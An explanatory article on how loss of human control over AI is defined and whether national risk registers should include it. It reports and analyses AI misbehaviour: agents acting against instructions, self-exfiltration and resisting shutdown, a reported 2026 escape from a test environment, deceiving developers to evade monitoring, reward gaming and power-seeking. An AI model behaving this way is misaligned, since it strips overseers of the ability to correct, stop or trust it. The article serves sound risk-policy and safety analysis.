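# Loss of human control over AI as a category in national risk frameworks

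## Human control of AI and national risk registers

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Computer scientists have worried about it since the early days of their field, and governments have discussed it since 2023. Governments already list and rank other grave dangers, such as pandemics, floods and blackouts, assign each one to a department, and prepare for them. The documents and procedures for this make up a country's national risk framework, and the published list of the most serious dangers is its national risk register. Whether loss of control belongs on such a list depends on what controlling an AI system involves and what a risk register is for.

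### AI agents and what it takes to control one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. For example, an agent asked to buy the ingredients for a recipe may open a browser, choose a shop, fill a basket and pay, whereas a chatbot asked for the recipe only returns text, and nothing else happens until a person acts on it.

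*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and counted a system as an agent only if it met four criteria. It had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant using software tools at least three times on its own initiative. It needed write access to a computer, so that it could make changes. And it had to cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

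Agents differ considerably in how much they leave to the user. On the five-level scale that Staufer and colleagues use, the user operates the system at level 1, collaborates with it at level 2, advises it at level 3, approves its actions at level 4, and only observes at level 5. Chat assistants are mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. Business agents often move between levels. An employee chooses an agent's triggers and limits, and an incoming email can then start it without anyone's involvement.

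Controlling an agent requires setting its goal, monitoring what it does, being able to stop or correct it in time, and taking responsibility for the result. Even after people set a goal, an AI system may not behave as they intended. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for cases where a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. A misaligned system can still be under control if people notice the problem and can stop the system.

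Users may be unable to see what an AI agent is doing or to stop it. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions, while 12 offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The figures come from public documents and correspondence with the companies, not from experiments, so a product may have an undocumented stop control. They describe products as they stood at the end of 2025.

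A means of stopping an AI system is of little use unless someone is watching and can act in time. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to step in first.

When more than one company shapes an AI agent, it can be unclear which is responsible for what the agent does. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's agents as a joint product of HubSpot, which supplies the platform, and the business that configures them. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

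### Meaningful human control

Human control that is more than nominal is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. A 2011 British military doctrine note described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and held that this could be legal. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It objected that a bare promise of "human control" meant very little, since a human sets some of the parameters for even the most autonomous weapon.

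The group asked instead for meaningful control over each attack and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weighed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The list doesn't include the ability to stop an attack once it has started. That omission makes some sense for a single strike, where the decision to begin matters most, but an AI agent may work for hours, so the ability to interrupt it matters much more.

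*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" for control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks, often without specifying which.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the theory that the slogan lacked. They began with why it is not enough to have a person "in the loop". That person might be pressing a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, with no information and no real alternative. Or the person might have both and still misjudge what the machine can do. Philosophers of free will had already asked when people control their own actions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted an answer from that debate into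 two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the relevant facts around it. Had the reasons or the facts been different, its behaviour would have been different too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

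Take a car with assisted cruise control. It satisfies tracking if it reliably keeps to the traffic rules and reacts to what is on the road. If it copes badly with cyclists, engineers can improve the car, or the city can give such cars a separate lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept either remedy, because what counts is how the car behaves in the surroundings it actually meets. Tracing is about the people. Suppose the engineers know that the car misses cyclists at dusk but assume that the driver is watching, while the driver accepts responsibility but believes that the car sees everything. The engineers have the understanding and the driver has the sense of responsibility. Nobody has both, so the car is outside meaningful human control even though a willing driver sits at the wheel and no one has misused anything. (The original version of this case has programmers and military commanders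 in place of engineers and a driver.)

Meeting the conditions for meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is culpable for that reason. Misuse of AI and loss of control over AI are therefore different dangers, even where the damage would look the same. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons a system ought to track, and people who agree on the technical facts can still disagree about that.

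People can have or lack control over how AI is developed, as well as over what an AI system does. Control over development includes deciding which systems to build, how to train and test them, and whether to release them. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, that as military systems become more autonomous, human authority shifts from the moment of action back to design, programming and authorisation. If that is right, human control of these systems will depend more on control over their development.

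The tracing condition would be harder to meet if AI systems built better AI systems with less and less human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement, because the condition requires a person somewhere in the system's history who understands what the system can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both kinds of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the Code's definition of the risk, which begins with people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition's list of possible causes ends with AI "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

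### What a national risk register is for

The United Kingdom is a convenient example because it publishes an unusual amount about its framework. Officials first write a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version, meant for people whose job is to prepare for emergencies, including those in businesses and charities. It contains 95 risks.

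In a progress report on its Resilience Action Plan, the UK government (2026) describes how it adds risks to its register. Officials ask experts inside and outside government which risks to include. A department takes charge of each risk and scores its likelihood and impact using the same method as for every other risk in the register. Panels of scientific and technical experts, each with an independent chair, then review the assessments. Each entry is based on a reasonable worst-case scenario, a description of the worst plausible form of the risk that planners use to score it and prepare for it.

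Once a risk is on the UK register, the department that assessed it is responsible for it and must ensure that arrangements exist for planning, response and recovery. The government explained in its response to the national Covid-19 inquiry that the body dealing with a subject every day has the expertise and contacts to lead. For risks that would affect the whole system at once, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, leads jointly with the responsible department.

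The government tests its plans through exercises. It has held its largest ever pandemic exercise, and Defence Online (2026) reports that a home defence exercise planned for 2027, Operation Albiston Shadow, will put ministers and hundreds of officials through several days of simulated hybrid attacks. Funding is less closely tied to register entries. The action plan's first objective is to assess how resilient the country is so that the government can direct resources where they are needed, and some spending, such as that on stockpiles and response teams, serves many risks. A danger without its own entry may still benefit from these shared preparations, but it has no owner with a scenario to plan against.

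The content of the scenario matters too. Britain's risk register had a pandemic entry before Covid-19, but the entry's worst case assumed influenza, and the UK government has since conceded that it was less prepared than it should have been. Planners now account for all five routes by which a disease can spread.

The UK government also classifies risks as acute or chronic. Its *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-limited event that needs a sudden emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Examples in the guide include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. The register covers acute risks. Chronic risks are in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, which was first published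 in July 2025 and assesses 26 of them by a different method. The owner of an acute risk must still show how chronic risks could contribute to it.

Loss of control is hard to classify as either an emergency or a chronic risk because it could take different forms. An AI agent that copied itself out of a company's computers and resisted shutdown would be an emergency with a clear start, while gradually handing over decisions to systems that nobody checks would be much more like a chronic risk.

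### How the two ideas met

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the possibility of machines taking control once, in a piece published after his death. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he did so. The computing pioneers I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised similar concerns.

Governments took up the subject collectively in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries attending signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. The declaration created no legal duties, but the summit set up a series of scientific reports, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that officials could cite.

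The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, finished in May 2024, called loss of control hypothetical and noted that there was little research on its likelihood. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, found modest progress since then towards AI capabilities that could undermine human control. The second full report, by Bengio and colleagues (February 2026), drew on evidence published before December 2025 and found early signs of those capabilities, though not at levels that would allow loss of control. The definition of loss of control changed slightly between reports, and other bodies use different definitions. Both full reports concluded that, despite the uncertainty, managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation, which risk registers exist to organise.

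In his annual threat update in October 2025, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, listed AI systems that might evade human oversight as a potential future risk. On 20 February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a written parliamentary question on whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept every risk in the register under review and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

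## Definitions and degrees of loss of control

Before officials can score loss of control, they have to decide which events count. A coding tool that deletes a file against instructions has escaped its user's control for a moment, and a system that nobody can switch off has escaped control in a much more serious sense. Published definitions set the threshold at very different points between these two cases, and the choice of definition largely determines how likely and how serious the risk appears.

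### Six definitions

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". In the 2025 edition, the second condition was "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether a very costly but possible recovery would count. Under the new wording it does. The change also affects when people can apply the term, because during an emergency they can usually tell whether they see a way to regain control but may not learn its cost until much later.

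The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, in which an AI system undermines human control. Its discussion of risks to human autonomy partly covers passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the 2025 wording and explicitly includes both kinds.

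The European Union's definition does not depend on whether control can be recovered. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken alone, those words cover very minor events, such as a user being unable to stop a model from cheating on a test. But the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Stix and colleagues conclude that the drafters did not mean to include minor events. The Code also supports this reading by telling companies to consider the probability and severity of harm when its list of risks is open to doubt. Irreversibility strengthens the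 case for calling a risk systemic but is not required.

On 29 September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill for a federal testing programme. The bill counts any of seven kinds of AI behaviour as a "loss-of-control scenario". The first six are acting contrary to instructions, breaking operators' rules, changing safety constraints without authorisation, working beyond the intended scope, pursuing goals the designers did not intend, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The seventh covers other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, and it is the only one that mentions harm. Since the bill defines an "AI system" as any model, program or tool, a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario. Such a broad definition is easier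 to defend in a testing programme, where small deviations are useful data, than it would be in an emergency plan.

The other text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), is a law that lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" among the critical safety incidents developers must report, but does not define loss of control. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes evading the control of a developer or user, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring can be reportable even if it has harmed no one, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.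 According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that result in harm.

The remaining two definitions come from research institutes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND Corporation report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, describe situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) report *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe a system that has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Their introduction differs slightly, referring to an operator who can't revert the system to an earlier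 safe state. An operator might be able to revert the system but not the outcome, for example by restoring a trading agent from a backup without recovering the money it lost.

| Definition | Can people regain control? | How capable must the system be? | Must harm follow? | What fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Only at extreme cost, or never | General-purpose, with advanced abilities to evade people's countermeasures | No, though recovery must be very costly or impossible | Control by anyone |
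| European Commission (Code of Practice) | No condition | Comparable to the most advanced models | The risk must be one of significant impact on the EU market | Control: directing, modifying or shutting down |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No condition | Any AI system | Only under the last of seven headings | Obedience to instructions, rules or limits; oversight under one heading |
| SB 53 | No condition | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Yes, death or bodily injury | Control, without a definition |
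| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | No condition | Autonomous and general-purpose | Yes, with potentially catastrophic consequences | Oversight |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | The operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert | No minimum | Unwanted outcomes of any size | The operator's control |

Only the International AI Safety Report's definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, and it covers two very different situations, one where regaining control is "extremely costly" and one where it is "impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its classification of incidents on this difference. It also points out that permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people could survive indefinitely in a world where they no longer decide anything important.

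None of the six definitions requires AI to be more intelligent than people. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers do, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Bengio and colleagues expect a system that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures, although experts disagree about the exact combination. A computing threshold like California's is much easier to check than a list of abilities, but it is a rough substitute for one, and the state's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks too.

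Whether the definition should include harm depends partly on why one thinks losing control is bad. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, cites a minority view that losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself. The more common view is that it puts people in a hazardous position, which may or may not lead to harm. A definition that requires harm excludes cases where control is lost but no harm follows.

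People can also have oversight of an AI system without control over it. For example, engineers may watch every step of an agent's work but have no means of interrupting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that writers on the subject often do not define control or specify what people lose when they lose it. The lack of definitions is a practical problem for a Californian developer, who has to decide whether an injury resulted from "loss of control" or from an ordinary malfunction.

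Stix and colleagues reviewed how older industries use "loss of control" and found no usage that would transfer to AI. In aviation the phrase usually means that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. In cybersecurity it can mean that someone has seen personal data without permission, and in the nuclear industry it can refer to a runaway reaction or a misplaced radioactive source.

### Three degrees: deviation, bounded and strict

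Stix and colleagues then tried to infer what researchers mean by loss of control from the disasters they describe. They searched 130 works for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome. They kept passages that met the definition of loss of control in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage.

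Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve disruption of critical infrastructure, and two involve an engineered pandemic. The other four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

The researchers plotted each scenario by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any processes it has already started. Persistence doesn't depend on whether the damage can be repaired, so a power cut that engineers end in an hour has low persistence even if it permanently ruins medicines.

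For both axes they used economic damage as a stand-in, on a logarithmic scale from 0 (one dollar) to 100 (550 trillion dollars):

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Every tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points to the score. The halfway mark is therefore only about $23 million in damage, and the least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

They divided the graph into three degrees:

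- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One example is a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. Another is OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this range.
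- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. The four extinction scenarios are here.

Deviation is the lowest of the three degrees, but Stix and colleagues do not consider it loss of control and exclude it from the rest of their study.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from American emergency planning. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which set the minimum loss for an event to count as national at $100 million for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, or 62 on their scale. The assessment is a sensible source for a threshold because officials already know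 it, but the choice of the higher figure matters a good deal. An AI system that did $500 million of damage would count only as a deviation, even though a wildfire that did the same damage would have been a national event under the 2011 assessment.

The 12 scenarios don't help to decide between the two figures. The least costly one costs more than 20 times the threshold, so all 12 would still exceed it if it were set at $100 million or $20 billion. Stix and colleagues infer from the absence of small scenarios that researchers don't use the term for small events. That may be right, but small scenarios may also be absent because people who write about AI disasters tend to choose large ones.

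A more serious weakness is that the graph's two axes use the same measurement. Lacking separate data on persistence, the researchers used each scenario's economic figure for both severity and persistence. They acknowledge this and argue that the two are roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show an event that is very damaging but brief, or one that does little damage but is very hard to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises bounded loss of control as high severity with low persistence. That would be a useful category, but it isn't quite what Stix and colleagues describe, and their method could not have placed any scenario in it.

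They acknowledge several other limits. None of the boundaries is exact, and the one for existential catastrophe is only illustrative because they found no published figure for it. Half of the damage estimates are their own rough calculations. Extinction may be over-represented because its damage is unusually easy to estimate, since the death toll is everyone. They excluded the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain to estimate. They also warn that control may be lost too gradually for anyone to identify when it happened, and that an event may begin in one category and end in another.

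### Control as a loop

Safety engineers approach the problem differently, starting from what keeps a system safe in normal operation. Barrett and colleagues apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers have used for decades in safety-critical industries. In STPA, a system is safe while it stays within certain limits, called safety constraints, and someone or something is responsible for keeping it there. If the system leaves those limits, control has failed.

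The method describes control as a loop. A controller decides what to do using a process model, its picture of the current state of the thing it controls. It acts through actuators and uses information from sensors about what happened to update the process model. For example, if a small team supervises an AI agent that issues refunds for an online shop, the team is the controller and the agent is the controlled process. The logs and alerts are the sensors, and the permission settings and the off switch are the actuators.

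If the agent starts refunding everyone, any part of this loop could have failed. The alerts may track the number of refunds but not their size. The information may be accurate but arrive the next morning. The team may have seen the figures and believed that a sale had just ended, in which case its process model was wrong. It may have understood the problem but had no rule for when to intervene. Or it may have pressed the off switch, which stopped new conversations but not payments in progress. An investigator who reports only that "the company lost control of the agent" has not identified which of these problems to fix.

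An analysis has four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The second step is to draw every loop in the control structure, including those in which managers control the supervisors and any in which the agent controls something else. The analyst then identifies which control actions would be unsafe, including failures to act, and finally looks for ways each could come about. One advantage over older methods is that the analysis can find hazards that arise without any component failing. For example, an agent that does exactly what its training rewarded and supervisors who follow their procedure exactly can still be dangerous in combination.

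An AI system can be a controlled process, supervised by engineers, and also a controller that adjusts the flow of power through a grid. When it acts as a controller, a mistake in its process model of the grid endangers everyone who relies on that power.

The loop is useful for writing a definition because it identifies what people lose, which is the ability to keep the system within its safety constraints. Most of the six lack such an account. However, the loop doesn't establish how much loss is enough. A company could write constraints so tight that it routinely loses control, or so loose that it never does. Barrett and colleagues also limit their work to a simple control system already in operation. They don't yet cover groups of agents, systems that improve themselves, or arrangements with no single controller, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI that matches or exceeds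 human ability in general. Their analysis therefore largely excludes the most feared forms of loss of control.

### A hypothetical case

The same event can count as a loss of control under one definition but not under another. For example, an AI company might be testing an unreleased model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, when a copy starts running on rented computers without authorisation. Staff find the copy and shut it down after three days, by which time it has caused $40 million of damage to other firms but hurt nobody.

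Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this is a loss-of-control scenario from the first minute, regardless of the damage, because the model is operating beyond the scope its developers intended. It probably meets the RAND definition too, since oversight failed to constrain the model and the consequences were unintended, but it is less clear that they were "potentially catastrophic". A $40 million loss is not a catastrophe, though investigators might conclude that it would have become one if the incident had lasted another week.

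The incident meets the IST definition on the second day, when the operator can neither prevent nor constrain what the model is doing. By the fourth day it no longer does, because the company has the model back in a safe state, though the damage remains. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, and measurable harm is one sign of level 4. The incident does not reach level 5, where corrective measures no longer work, because the shutdown worked.

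The EU Code applies during development as well as after release, so it covers the unreleased model. For three days nobody could reliably direct the model or shut it down, which meets the Code's definition of loss of control if read literally. The event does not qualify as a systemic risk, because $40 million spread over a few firms is not a significant impact on the EU market. The company would still have to take the episode seriously as evidence of what the model might do on a larger scale.

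California would not count this case as a critical safety incident unless the model had deceived its developer to get around the controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would also count if the loss of control injured even one person, but not if it caused another $900 million of property damage.

Under the 2026 wording of the International AI Safety Report, the incident almost certainly does not count as loss of control, because the company regained control within days and at a bearable cost. The 2025 wording is harder to apply. On the second day, staff who did not know where the model was running could honestly have said that they saw no clear path to regaining control, but two days later they would have had to retract that.

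In the taxonomy of Stix and colleagues, the event scores 52, well below the threshold of 62, and is a deviation. That label fits badly because a deviation is supposed to be simple to stop at little or no cost, and this one took three days of searching. The event cost too little for the middle category but was too hard to stop for the lowest one. This mismatch is to be expected because the scale measures persistence in dollars.

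In the engineers' terms, control failed, and it is useful to know where. The company may have monitored only its own machines and not the rented ones. Staff may have believed that the model was still in its test environment. Or they may have known where it was but been unable to stop it without the cloud provider's help, which nobody had arranged in advance. Each of these failures would need a different fix, and that fix would be the same whether the damage came to $40 million or $40 billion.

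### What a register needs from a definition

A risk register entry needs a likelihood, an impact and a scenario that a department can plan for. Defining loss of control too broadly makes all three useless. If every disobedient chatbot counts, loss of control is certain to occur, its typical impact is close to nothing, and the responsible department has no reason to prefer one scenario to another. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf", where officials hear the term so often for trivial events that they come to regard the whole risk as speculative.

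At the other extreme, a definition that covers only extinction leaves the department with little to do. It can support prevention, but not response and recovery, which take up much of emergency planning, because nobody would be left to recover. There are also no past events from which to estimate a likelihood. The definition would exclude the scenarios a government could prepare for, such as an AI system locking hospitals and ports out of their own computers for weeks. Such scenarios make up two thirds of the concrete ones that Stix and colleagues found.

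These extremes are far apart, and the American thresholds suggest one possible definition between them. A register could count an event as loss of control if an AI system operates outside the control of the people responsible for it and the harm, or the effort needed to stop it, is large enough to call for a national response. The loss of control need not be permanent. The reasonable worst-case scenario separately addresses how severe the event could become. The lower limit should include effort as well as money, because a system that nobody can find or stop may need a national response before it has done much damage.

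The three-day case would probably fall below such a limit, which is acceptable as long as another definition covers it. Stix and colleagues think a few small, contained incidents may turn out to be early warnings of larger ones. To learn from these, a government needs a broader definition for reporting incidents than for ranking national emergencies.

Passive loss of control is hard to define by a threshold because it may never produce an event to measure. People may notice only in retrospect that they had lost the ability to overrule the systems they relied on. In the British framework, it would belong with the chronic risks. A single definition of loss of control could not both require a threshold and include these slow cases.

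## How Bengio et al. 2024 and Hendrycks et al. 2023 describe the risk

Two papers from 2023 explain how people could lose control of AI, suddenly or gradually. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, is written for a wide audience and draws on many historical disasters. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, is shorter and was published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Both papers argue that a loss of control could happen and that governments should prepare early, but neither estimates how likely it is.

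### From fast progress to irreversible loss

Bengio and colleagues begin with the pace of AI development. When they wrote, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply that the effective computing power used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. Technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. If spending kept tripling each year, it would grow 100-fold in just over four years and 1,000-fold in just over six. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability, and thought people should take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical fields before 2040.

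Companies were also trying to make AI autonomous. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was not an agent, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and use other software.

The next step in the argument is that developers have no reliable way to give an autonomous system the goals they intend. The reward signal used in training usually captures only part of what developers want. For example, a system rewarded for closing customer complaints may learn to close them without resolving them. Training data also cannot cover every situation, so a system may behave well in familiar conditions and pursue something undesirable in new ones. A malicious developer could also give a system a harmful goal deliberately.

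A system with the wrong goal is much less dangerous if people can stop it. Bengio and colleagues doubt that they always could. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have long been able to spread and avoid detection, and AI was getting better at hacking, manipulation and planning. The paper lists several things a future system might do to advance its goal:

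- gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, and form coalitions with people and other AI systems;
- copy itself across servers around the world so that nobody could shut it down;
- insert security flaws into the code it writes for others, then exploit them to control the computers behind banking, supply chains, armed forces and governments;
- use weapons, including biological ones, in an open conflict.

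An AI system would need none of these methods if people handed over control themselves. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armed forces may have to cut back on expensive human checks of its decisions or lose to rivals that do. The paper describes the same consequences for this passive loss of control as for the active kind. Human intervention stops working, harms escalate, and the outcome could be the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

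### What the papers asked for

Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Hendrycks and colleagues put the figure at about 2% for the top machine-learning venues. The share of publications is a rough measure of effort because companies do not publish everything, and some safety work also makes AI more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of training a chatbot to satisfy its users, which makes it less toxic but also better at planning and writing code.

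In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that at least 30% of a company's research scientists work on safety.

Funding alone would not be enough, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A slightly different test, or an improvement after training, may bring the ability out. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted developers of frontier models to bear the burden of proof. Each would have to make a safety case, as companies in aviation and medical devices already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer's plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Governments would set those limits and employ experts to check the argument.

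Bengio et al. (2024) also wanted governments to know much more about what companies were doing. Their proposals include a register of frontier systems, monitoring of supercomputer use, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports, and full access for outside auditors from the start of development. Calls for disclosure continued after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026. Helen Toner of Georgetown University urged OpenAI to share far more detail so that others could learn from the incident, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

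"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" (Bengio et al. 2024) argues that governments should be ready to license the development of AI that could escape human control, restrict its autonomy in important roles, and halt its development or use. Because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, the paper recommends rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Until such rules exist, it recommends that companies publish "if-then" commitments stating which safety measures they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

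Most of these measures are meant to prevent a loss of control, and the paper has little about what a government should do once one has begun. Hendrycks and colleagues come a little closer to emergency planning. They want AI companies to have response plans for safety incidents and countries to build a shared international off-switch for AI systems. They also want cloud providers to be legally liable for unsafe agents on their servers, which would give providers a reason to shut those agents down.

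### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks et al. sort catastrophic AI risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional, as when terrorists use AI to design a pathogen or someone deliberately releases an uncontrolled agent. An AI race is a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies and countries to use unsafe systems they would not otherwise choose. Organisational risks are accidents at the companies that build or run AI, which Hendrycks et al. compare with the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. "Rogue AIs" are systems that pursue goals against people's interests.

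Any of these causes, alone or combined, could lead people to lose control of AI. In one of the paper's examples, a company racing its competitors spends less on information security, its model leaks, and someone with bad intentions obtains it. A government that assigned each cause to a different department could easily miss such a sequence.

### How a system could go rogue

The chapter on rogue AI describes four mechanisms and calls them more speculative than the rest of the paper. The best documented is proxy gaming. Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they train a system on a proxy, a substitute that usually goes along with it. The system then finds a way to score well on the proxy without doing what they wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The agent found a spot where it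 could hit the same three targets repeatedly and scored more points than it would have by completing the course, despite crashing and setting its boat on fire.

Proxy gaming can also do harm. American healthcare software used patients' recent medical costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. Because less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software gave a white patient and a much sicker black patient the same risk score, and it identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have.

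Goal drift is a change in a system's goals over time. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could happen through "intrinsification", in which something useful as a means becomes an end in itself. For example, people first value money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, might similarly come to seek conditions that often accompanied the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues have no example of this in an AI system and describe this part of the paper as its most speculative. Goal drift is much more likely if a system continues to learn after training or if many systems influence one another.

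"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks et al. 2023) argues that power-seeking could follow from almost any goal. In Stuart Russell's example, an agent that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful to it even though nobody asked it to value its own survival. Money, computing power and influence are useful in the same way. As evidence from real systems, the paper cites a game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to build shelters out of nearby objects, although they were rewarded only for staying hidden. The experiment shows that agents can discover useful intermediate steps, but it does not show them seeking power over people.

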